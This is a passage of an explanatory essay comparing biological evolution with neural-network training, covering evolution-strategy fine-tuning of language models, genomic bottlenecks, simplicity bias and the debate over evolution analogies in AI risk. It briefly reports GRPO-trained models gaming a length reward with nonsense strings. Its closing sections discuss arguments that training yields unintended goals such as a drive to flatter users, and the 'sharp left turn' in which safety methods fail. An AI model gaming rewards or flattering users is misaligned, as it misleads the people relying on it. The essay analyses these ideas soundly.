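For a, the program adds the scores of the two copies with a higher a, subtracts the other two scores and divides by Nσ, which is 0.4. This gives 0.740, and the same calculation for b gives 1.495. The exact slopes of the score are 0.75 and 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weights move to (1.148, 0.799), very close to the (1.150, 0.800) that gradient descent reached in one step.

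The small difference arises because evolution strategies follow the slope of the average score of the copies around a point, not the slope of the score at the point itself. With σ = 0.01 the first slope would be 0.7499, but with σ = 1 it would be −0.25, and the program would lower a even though raising it improves the network. A larger a makes the output more sensitive to changes in b, which lowers the copies' average score. Large perturbations therefore favour weights that still score well when disturbed.

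The method needs only scores, so it also works where no slope exists, for example when an answer is either right or wrong. Its weakness is that N copies test only N random directions, while a language model has billions of weights. In the table, for example, the first two copies share the same change in *a*, so comparing them wouldn't show how *a* affects the score.

### Thirty copies of a language model

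In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues adjusted all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 30 copies per step. Earlier work had used 10,000 copies or more for networks with at most a few million parameters. If the score changed in exact proportion to changes in the weights, only about 1/7,000 of the length of a step from 30 copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights would lie along the gradient. Qiu and colleagues do not know why so few copies are enough. They suggest that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a particular task, may depend on only a small number of directions.

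Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods. In both, the model varies its answers by choosing tokens partly at random, and backpropagation then makes the better answers more likely. Evolution strategies instead make random changes to the weights of copies of the model, and each copy always picks its most probable next token. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with GRPO comparing 30 answers to each question.

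| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Every method learned from the same number of scored answers. Qiu and colleagues used one set of settings for all the evolution strategies runs but tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement-learning run. In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth of the scored answers to match the final accuracy of reinforcement learning.

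In a second test, the reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. Models trained with GRPO sometimes scored well by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, unless a penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such tricks are harder to exploit when all the slightly altered copies of a model have to score well too, but they have no direct evidence for this.

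A second laboratory did not reproduce the advantage on Countdown. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same implementation of evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons, usually by three or four percentage points. Much of the disagreement comes from GRPO's higher Countdown scores in the second study. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO reached 37.6% instead of the earlier 13.0%, while evolution strategies scored 15.2%, close to the earlier 16.8%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, both methods scored higher than in the first study, GRPO with 56.4% instead of 14.8% and evolution strategies with 53.0% instead of 37.3%. Both studies found that evolution strategies can fine-tune such models,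 but together they do not show that evolution strategies do it better than a well-run gradient method.

### Forgetting and the size of the changes

Abdi and colleagues also tested whether the Qwen model lost earlier abilities as it was trained on Countdown, by tracking its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling as training continued and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

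After 500 steps, evolution strategies had also moved the weights about a thousand times as far in total as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their original values, whereas evolution strategies changed most weights in nearly every part of the network by more than that.

The update rule explains much of this difference. In one of their length experiments, Qiu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005, which already includes the division by σ, and rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1. With 30 copies, noise moves every weight by about 0.0005/√30, or 0.00009, per step, even if the weight has nothing to do with the task. This is about 90 times the threshold of a millionth. Over 500 steps, such a weight drifts by about 0.002. Gradient descent causes no such drift, because the loss has zero slope with respect to a weight that doesn't affect it.

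It is less clear that the drift causes the forgetting. Weights can move far without harm in directions that hardly change the network's behaviour. In the length experiment, Qiu and colleagues found that one set of models trained with evolution strategies stayed much closer to the original model's behaviour than GRPO models with a similar reward did. Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting with only one model, one new task and one old task, and note that a larger population would reduce the noise. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, under suitable training settings, models largely keep their other abilities despite large changes to the weights. It attributes the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues found to overfitting on the training set. They had trained on only 200 examples, and performance on the old task kept falling long after the model had stopped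 improving on Countdown, which fits that explanation.

### A million copies from scratch

Random search can do surprisingly well near weights that gradient descent has already produced, which is where fine-tuning starts. Training from random weights is a harder test. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues attempted it in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), using up to 1,048,576 copies of the network per step on a single GPU.

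To reduce the computation, their method, EGGROLL, generates the noise for each table of weights by multiplying one random column by one random row. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights then needs 2,000 random numbers per copy instead of a million. The GPU efficiently does the main calculation with the shared weights for all copies together, then adds a quick correction for each. Every copy's noise has rank one, but the weighted sum over many copies does not, so training can still change the table in any direction. For models with billions of parameters, this made training about a hundred times as fast as with ordinary noise.

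The network trained from scratch has about 4.9 million weights, all whole numbers between −127 and 127, and reads text one character at a time. It has no ReLU or similar function, because clipping results to this range already makes it non-linear. The program compares copies of the network in pairs, with noise added to one copy and the opposite noise added to the other, and records only which copy predicted the text better. It then moves a weight up or down by one if the results favor that direction clearly enough, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

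The best run reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer that Sarkar and colleagues trained with backpropagation and SGD.

| | Evolution strategies | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Recurrent network | Transformer |
| Layers and width | 6 layers, width 256 | 6 layers, width 256 |
| Weights | 8-bit integers | 32-bit decimals |
| Text sequences per step | 16 | 16 |
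| GPU-hours | About 180 | 1 |
| Test loss (bits per byte) | 3.40 | 3.58 |

The GPU-hours are relative to the transformer's. The lower loss does not show that evolution strategies are the better optimiser, since the two runs also differ in architecture, number format and computation, and the baseline used plain SGD instead of Adam. Holding the amount of text per step fixed also helps the method that can use more computation on each sequence. In the largest run, 65,536 copies of the network read every sequence.

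Both models were also weak. Guessing every byte with equal probability would give a loss of 8 bits per byte, while a good language model's loss, given earlier as 2.9 bits per token, is about 0.7 bits per byte. Still, the experiment shows that a language model can learn from random weights without any gradient, and that this takes a very large population. With only two copies per step, the same network did far worse on the same data.

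Evolution strategies may still be the practical choice when they suit the hardware better. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown, giving each method the same GPU and the same time. EGGROLL, an evolution strategy, reached 35% accuracy, while GRPO, which uses gradient descent, reached 23%. Because EGGROLL doesn't need backpropagation, the GPU had room for 1,024 answers at once instead of 64. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally well.

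### Two networks that draw the same skull

All these experiments compared scores, but two networks with the same outputs can work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel shows everything it can do. Each hidden unit also produces a value for every pixel, so researchers can view those values as a picture.

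The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then mutated the networks that generated those pictures, changing weights and occasionally adding units or connections. Visitors could publish a result, and others could continue from it. Nobody set a target, and over many generations the visitors arrived at thousands of recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

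Kumar and colleagues rewrote these three networks as ordinary layered ones that do exactly the same calculation. They then kept the architecture, replaced the weights with random ones and trained each network to reproduce its finished picture. They call the method SGD, but each of the 100,000 steps used all 65,536 pixels, so it was full-batch gradient descent. The trained networks reproduced the pictures almost perfectly.

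Two networks can draw the same picture with the same loss but compute it differently. For example, a face might have eyes at horizontal positions −0.5 and 0.5. One network might first compute each pixel's distance from the middle line, which is the same for both eyes, and darken every pixel where this distance is near 0.5. Another might use a separate unit for each eye. Changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the first network moves both eyes outwards, while the same change to one unit in the second moves only one eye, making the face lopsided.

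Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement fractured, because separate parts of the network do the same job. They call a network entangled if parts that should be independent affect one another, for example if one weight changes both the stem and body of the apple. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and some units corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the skull network trained by gradient descent, the hidden units showed irregular patches, and the two halves matched only in the final output.

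Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved networks, individual weights opened the skull's mouth, closed one eye or swung the apple's stem, and the rest of the picture usually stayed intact. In the trained networks, almost every change distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. They chose the printed examples to show both kinds of network at their best, and published all the others. They saw the same contrast when they changed many weights together in random directions. Networks with only ReLU units were fractured too.

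### Optimiser or history?

The two searches differed in more than the optimiser. Gradient descent was used to reproduce the skull from the first step, whereas the Picbreeder visitors were not trying to make one. They found a symmetric pattern early on, then a face-like shape and only later the skull, which inherited the symmetry. People also tend to like symmetric pictures, so the visitors' choices may have favoured symmetry directly. NEAT started with small networks and gradually added parts, whereas gradient descent trained a full-sized network from the start. Kumar and colleagues also tried gradient descent on the original, sparser wiring that evolution had produced, starting from random weights, but all three attempts got stuck.

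The weight test favours the evolved networks. At each generation, Picbreeder visitors chose the mutated copies they liked. A network whose mutations usually ruined the picture would have given them little to choose from, so selection favoured networks whose pictures stayed coherent when mutated. Gradient descent evaluated only the current weights, not perturbed copies. The contrast may therefore be real but still be weak evidence of what evolution would do with a fixed target.

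An older experiment suggests the target matters more than the optimiser. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder images, without people choosing which images to breed. The resulting networks had considerably more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues read this as a hint of fracture, and say open-ended search may matter more than the choice between NEAT and SGD.

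Later work supports a mixed explanation. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images made the choices. Changing the weights of one of the resulting skull networks altered the picture fairly smoothly, unlike in the SGD network, but the weights did not control separate features such as the mouth or eyes. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections, so architecture is part of the cause.

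Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured as well. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but that doesn't show whether it uses one procedure for both sums or two that both work. Training on one picture also does little to make a network learn that faces in general are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls to see whether a shared structure emerges, but they have not done it.

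### Evolving the starting weights

Evolution and learning can work together. Animals inherit the beginnings of a brain and then learn during their lives, but they do not pass on what they have learned through their genes. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) imitated this with small networks in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. In each generation, they trained every network by gradient descent before scoring it, so selection favored networks that learned well rather than ones that performed well before training. The offspring of the best networks inherited the weights their parents had started with, plus random noise.

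One task was to learn the attributes of items, for example that a canary can fly and sing. Midler and Pan Vazquez first trained the same network by gradient descent alone and by ordinary evolution, without any learning within a generation. The network learned the task with both methods, and each time it separated plants from animals before it separated birds from fish. This is a cleaner comparison than the one with Picbreeder because the architecture and the goal were the same for both methods.

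After 4,000 generations of evolving the starting weights, the untrained offspring were no better at the task than random networks. But gradient descent needed only 148 passes through the data to train them, compared with 1,597 from ordinary random weights. The offspring also learned the broad and narrow categories at about the same time.

With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each, evolution used 40 million passes to achieve this speed, which saved only about 1,450. Midler and Pan Vazquez also tested the networks on the same task they had evolved for, so the result doesn't show that the networks would learn something new faster.

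Part of the gain may come from mutation alone, without selection. Each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, this noise alone would give the weights a standard deviation of about 0.63, compared with 0.06 at the start. Larger starting weights often speed up learning and make a network less likely to learn strong patterns first, as in the matrix factorisation example. Midler and Pan Vazquez observed both effects, but they did not test networks mutated without selection, so it is unclear how much selection contributed.

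## Genomes and weights compared

The human genome is a string of about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Each base is one of four kinds and so carries at most two bits, which gives the genome a maximum of 750 megabytes. It guides the growth of a brain with around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome. A computer runs those parameters directly as a network, whereas cells must first use the genome to build a brain. Much of the argument over whether training resembles evolution is about this difference.

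### Why the genome cannot list the brain's connections

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated how many bits a full list of the brain's connections would need. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so identifying the neuron a synapse connects to takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that comes to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, and the list would still omit the strength of each connection. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. *Lost in translation* uses a far lower estimate of one bit per synapse, and the genome is still too small by a factor of about 17,000.

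A genome can be large enough to specify all the wiring of a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect to which needs about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome of some 100 million bases could hold that table about 2,000 times over, and the wiring is nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

Raw size is only an upper limit on useful information. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large as the human genome, much of which is repetitive. If we guess that a tenth of the human genome is useful and that a tenth of that concerns the brain's wiring, 7.5 megabytes remain. The model's 810 gigabytes are also an overestimate. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the most that small transformers could memorise, it would hold about 180 gigabytes. With both corrections, the ratio rises from about 1,000 to 24,000.

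Zador concludes that the genome of a large-brained animal must contain rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. A rule can be much shorter than the thing it produces. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" wires a simple grid of any size. Real nerve fibres find their targets partly by marker molecules on the surfaces of other cells. Much of the brain also seems to consist of repeated modules, which need only one set of rules.

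### From genome to body

The order of the bases in a gene directly determines the order of the building blocks in a protein, but DNA does not determine the shape of a body so directly. Some stretches of DNA are binding sites, where proteins attach and make nearby genes more or less active. Other genes produce those proteins, so the genes regulate one another in a network. In an embryo, different genes are active in different cells. The cells divide, exchange signals and turn into different types, and their interactions shape the body.

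A small genetic change can therefore have a large effect. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes an experiment in which altering the pathways that control eye development made fruit flies grow fairly complete eye-like structures on their wings. The flies already had the genes for building an eye, and the change only started the process in a new place. Many details also develop without specific genetic instructions. In the growing limb of a four-legged animal, muscles and other tissues form around the early bone in response to its signals, so a mutation that alters the bones does not need a matching mutation for every other tissue. The developing brain grows too many synapses and then loses the weaker ones.

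Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, reject the popular idea that the genome is a blueprint. A blueprint has a part for each part of the building, but does not explain how to build it. It also leaves little room for variation, whereas genetically identical animals differ even when raised in nearly identical conditions. A recipe is a closer comparison, because it relies on the chemistry of baking without describing it. Mitchell and Cheney instead compare the genome and development to parts of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images into short lists of numbers and to produce similar images from such lists. The genome corresponds to the list, and development to the decoder, the half of the network that expands the list into an image. The comparison is imperfect, because an embryo builds its own decoder as it grows, which changes which parts of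 the DNA its cells can use.

A neural network's parameters define the network directly, without a stage like the development that lies between a genome and a body. In an ordinary layer, changing one weight changes one connection, whereas changing one base in a genome can alter many parts of a body.

### A genome for artificial networks

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) built an artificial version of the bottleneck. A "p-network" (for phenotype) does the task, and a much smaller "g-network" (for genome) produces its weights. Every neuron in the p-network has a binary label. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the weight between them. Repeating this for every pair produces all of the p-network's weights.

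For handwritten digits, the p-network had 636,010 parameters. Each label was ten bits long, so the g-network had 20 inputs, followed by layers of 30, 10 and 1 units, for a total of 951 parameters. The compressed version consisted of two such networks, a tiny third one for the hidden units' constants, and ten constants stored directly. Together these had 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the p-network.

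Training went back and forth between the two levels:

1. The p-network trained briefly on 10,000 images.
2. The g-network trained to reproduce the resulting weights.
3. The g-network's imperfect copy became the p-network's new starting point.

After 500 rounds, Shuvaev and colleagues tested p-networks with weights taken directly from the g-network. The table compares these p-networks with networks trained in the ordinary way.

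| Task | Compression | Result straight from the g-network | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500-fold | near the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | near the trained score | – |

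Shuffling the digit network's weights reduced it to guessing, so the g-network had captured their arrangement and not just their typical sizes. Still, even the 322-fold compression raised the error rate from 2% to 6%, and every ratio in the table is far below the brain's 600,000. The experiment shows that some networks work fairly well and also follow short wiring rules. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks with such regular weights, because the repeated passes through the g-network pushed training towards them.

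Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that the bottleneck would keep the most general features and discard the rest. The evidence for this is mixed. Starting from compressed digit weights made a network slightly slower to learn pictures of clothes. When only the first layer came from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a compressed copy helped more than an exact one. The new network reached 50% accuracy on photographs of house numbers after 3.2 passes through the data with the compressed copy and 4.8 with the exact one. Transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Compressed networks began at a higher level but did not learn faster from there. The best result came from a simulated cheetah. Networks trained without compression often made it tumble or slide on its back, while compressed ones made it run normally and adapted faster when gravity rose by half.

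Gradient descent trained both the genome and the network's weights, and the weights learned in one "lifetime" were used to update the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic. The experiment therefore tests the encoding, not natural selection. It also shows that engineers could build a bottleneck into gradient descent.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) compares training a network's weights directly with producing them from a small generator. The network reads a string of bits and keeps track of whether the last two, three, four and so on contain an odd number of 1s, with a separate module of neurons for each task. With 80 neurons per module and tasks of up to 40 bits, direct training has to set about 243,000 weights between modules. The generator that produces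 these weights has roughly 3,000 parameters, and its size hardly grows as tasks are added. In the example networks examined, direct training produced unrelated patterns of connections between different pairs of modules, while the generator produced similar ones. The networks with generated connections also withstood random changes better when modules were small. Some of the irregularity of trained networks therefore comes from adjusting each weight separately rather than from gradient descent itself.

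*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that, before any training, networks grown from a compact genome were 8.4 times as likely to be competent as randomly wired ones. The two groups' weights also came from different distributions, so growth may not explain the whole difference.

### Simple forms arise more often

A small genome is one reason to expect regularity in organisms. Another is that more genotypes usually produce a given simple phenotype than a given complex one, just as more parameter settings usually produce a given simple function. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues looked for this bias in 34,287 protein complexes, which are clusters of protein molecules that assemble themselves. Among complexes with six units, the most common forms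 were symmetric and needed few different kinds of binding surface.

Natural selection might have favoured symmetry because it is useful, so Johnston and colleagues also simulated a case where symmetry gave no advantage. In the simulation, a 384-bit genome set the edges of up to 16 kinds of square tile, which stuck together along matching edges. Fitness depended only on the number of tiles in the finished shape and was highest at 16, so all 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes were equally fit. The 17 most symmetric ones, just over a millionth of the total, made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population.

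The reason resembles the one for idle hidden units in a neural network. A two-by-two square needs only one kind of tile with one pair of matching edges. An irregular shape may need several kinds, each with its own matching edges, so more of the genome has to take specific values. More genomes therefore produce the square, and random mutations produce it sooner. A rare shape may never appear in time to compete, even if it is fitter.

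Natural RNA molecules fit this account. Strands of 30 bases can fold into about 3 million shapes, but a database of natural RNA contains only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. The more often random sequences fold into a shape, the more often it tends to appear in the database (a correlation of 0.71). In a model of the yeast cell cycle with 156 chemical parameters, random parameter values produced the rhythm of real yeast more often than any other, and it was also the simplest rhythm they produced.

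The evidence for the bias is good for molecules but weaker for whole bodies. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak in traits that depend on many genes and already vary a lot within a population, the traits that Lande's equation describes best. They also say that the very close match between tiles and proteins is probably partly due to chance. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins bred on a computer, but predicts that clear evidence from real development will be harder to get. Where the bias exists, it comes from the map between genotypes and phenotypes rather than from selection, and it obeys the complexity bound that Dingle and colleagues derived for neural networks and other maps.

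### A short design that nobody could explain

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of 100 logic cells did and how it connected to its four neighbours. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Many people thought this was impossible. The circuit had no clock, and its cells respond in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

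The program began with 50 random strings and tested each on the real chip. It bred every new generation mainly from the better strings, by mixing pairs and flipping an average of 2.7 bits per string. The search made no progress with an early score that counted only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold. With a score that rewarded small improvements, the circuit worked without visible errors after about 4,100 generations. The whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

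Thompson then held cells at constant outputs, one after another, and found that the circuit used only 32 of them. A few cells had no connection that could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. He suggested that they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked across the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved but began to make mistakes outside that range. When he loaded it into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

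Analysts later explained most of the circuit but not how it measures time. The circuit appears completely inactive during a pulse, yet its output settles at the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. The analysts suspected a slow build-up of charge somewhere in the chip but could not confirm it.

The entire design fits into 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes, so its opacity doesn't come from its size. Engineers keep circuits understandable by dividing them into parts and restricting how the parts interact. Thompson imposed no such limits, and his score depended only on the output, as a network's loss does. His circuit is good evidence that a search judged only by results can produce a working design its maker can't explain. But the circuit's behaviour also depends on the physics of one particular chip, much as a genome needs a cell to do anything. A neural network's parameters give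 nearly the same outputs on any suitable computer, and researchers can read every value, so its opacity must come from something other than stray electrical effects.

### Rival ways to match evolution with training

People who compare evolution with training disagree about which part of one corresponds to which part of the other.

| What the genome corresponds to | What gradient descent corresponds to | What lifetime learning corresponds to |
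|---|---|---|
| The weights | Natural selection | No particular part |
| The architecture, starting weights and learning rule | Lifetime learning | Gradient descent |
| The weights | Natural selection | Learning from the prompt |

Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, takes the view in the top row and calls natural selection "basically the same process as gradient descent" in *AI is found, not designed*. If so, useful structure should build up through many small improvements without a designer, and people should have to dissect the result to learn how it works. Both predictions hold for trained networks. But the two processes match mathematically only under narrow conditions, and training has no stage like biological development. Erden and Faltings suggest a version in which the random starting weights are the variation and gradient descent selects among them. They argue that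 because nothing renews that variation, new training can only overwrite what the network has already learned. Their account fits the forgetting often seen in networks, but like Arthur's, it stretches the idea of selection.

CuriousApe11 (2023) proposed the match in the middle row in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*. Natural selection shaped the brain's layout, its wiring at birth and the rules by which its synapses change. In artificial networks, people choose the equivalents of these, and gradient descent does what learning does in a brain. Steven Byrnes agreed in reply that evolution is mostly designing a learning algorithm that runs within a lifetime. If so, how a child learns is a better guide to what training produces than how a species evolved.

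Byrnes and Zador draw nearly opposite conclusions from the genomic bottleneck, the genome's inability to contain what the synapses store. Zador points out that short rules can wire a large brain before it has any experience, and many animals can do a great deal at birth. Colts walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their own species. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for training networks as "supervised learning", because training has to supply what animals get from both evolution and learning. Byrnes acknowledges a rival school, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, that gives lifetime learning a smaller role. The bottleneck limits how much detail the genome can specify, but we can't infer from it how much of an adult's ability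 comes from experience, which probably differs a lot between a spider and a person.

Jacob Buckman argues for the bottom row in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. Training a language model is slow, takes far more text than any person reads and can wipe out old skills. Learning from the prompt is fast and needs only a few examples, as human learning often does. On this view, a model's training data should be compared with the experience of all a child's ancestors, not with what the child hears. Buckman himself raises the objections that large models have more parameters than human DNA has bases, and that a model at the start of a conversation can do far more than a newborn. Another objection is that what a model learns from a prompt leaves its weights unchanged and normally disappears with the conversation, while people's synapses change and they remember the next day.

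Weights do not correspond exactly to either genomes or synapses, because they do two jobs that biology keeps separate. They are a file that people copy between machines, like a genome, and also the connections that do the computing, like synapses. Genome size is the useful comparison for how many bits a search can store, while synapses are the better comparison for how experience changes behaviour.

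### Unintended goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe AI minds as "grown rather than crafted" in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that developers play the role of natural selection, because they reinforce behaviour without knowing which structures produce it. As a claim about structure, this is well supported by evidence that doesn't depend on biology, such as the circles in the modular-addition network.

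Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that such training produces goals that nobody intended. Squirrels hoard nuts without any aim of spreading their genes, and people crave sugar because sweetness once signaled nourishing food. In the same way, they argue, models that earned approval for pleasing users have acquired something like a drive to flatter them. This claim requires that the undesigned structure amount to a drive, and that the drive persist in new situations and depart from what the developers wanted.

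In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares also stress how far gradient descent differs from natural selection, and they warn against loose biological analogies in general. Selection could add only a handful of bits per generation to the human genome, while every batch of text yields a slope for each of billions of parameters. Not all of this is lasting information, but the gap is still large. Requential coding needed a twentieth of a bit per token, and at that rate a batch of a million tokens would add up to 50,000 bits. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that selection favoured simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. For example, genes that made people genuinely friendly were a simple way to make them good allies. Gradient descent has room for huge numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it could produce friendly behaviour without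 making the model friendly.

Their two arguments are compatible, but the second weakens evolution as a guide to what goals a model will have. A method that can store many detailed patterns might also capture the intended behaviour more exactly than a few genes could. Quintin Pope objects to the analogy on other grounds in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that each person learns afresh from birth, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs on different data than one trained system moved to a new setting. Byrnes thinks evolution is still a fair example of one limited point, that a system trained with a reward need not have the goal of maximising it. Such an example shows that unintended goals are possible, but not how common they are.

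### Sudden gains in ability

The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is the idea that an AI's abilities will at some point leap ahead, and that the methods for keeping it safe will then fail. Its supporters often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time while their genes barely changed. Pope argues that this happened because culture began to preserve what people learned, when previously nearly everything an animal learned was lost at its death. At two updates per second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step that evolution takes. Once culture preserved even a ten-thousandth of them, knowledge could grow about 100,000 times as fast as genes had allowed. Developers don't train AI by running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and making one small change to the design, so he sees no similar mass of lost learning that AI could begin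 to keep.

Jan Kulveit replied that animals were passing on more than genes long before humans existed. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. If better transmission between generations had been an easy gain, evolution should have exploited it earlier. Kulveit suggested that culture may instead have been a new search process, in which ideas vary, spread and compete. This process would have soon found fire, language and trade. One critic objected that little general knowledge can be passed on without language. Kulveit answered that language is the kind of invention that can arrive suddenly.

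Pope's conclusion depends on knowing why human abilities took off, and Kulveit's reply makes the explanation look much less certain. The reply does not support the opposite conclusion, that AI will take off as humans did, because an event nobody can explain is poor evidence that it will happen again with AI. Kulveit, like Pope, distrusts strong conclusions drawn from human evolution. Pope thinks AI could still advance very fast in ways that have no parallel in human evolution, such as by doing AI research or gathering its own training data.
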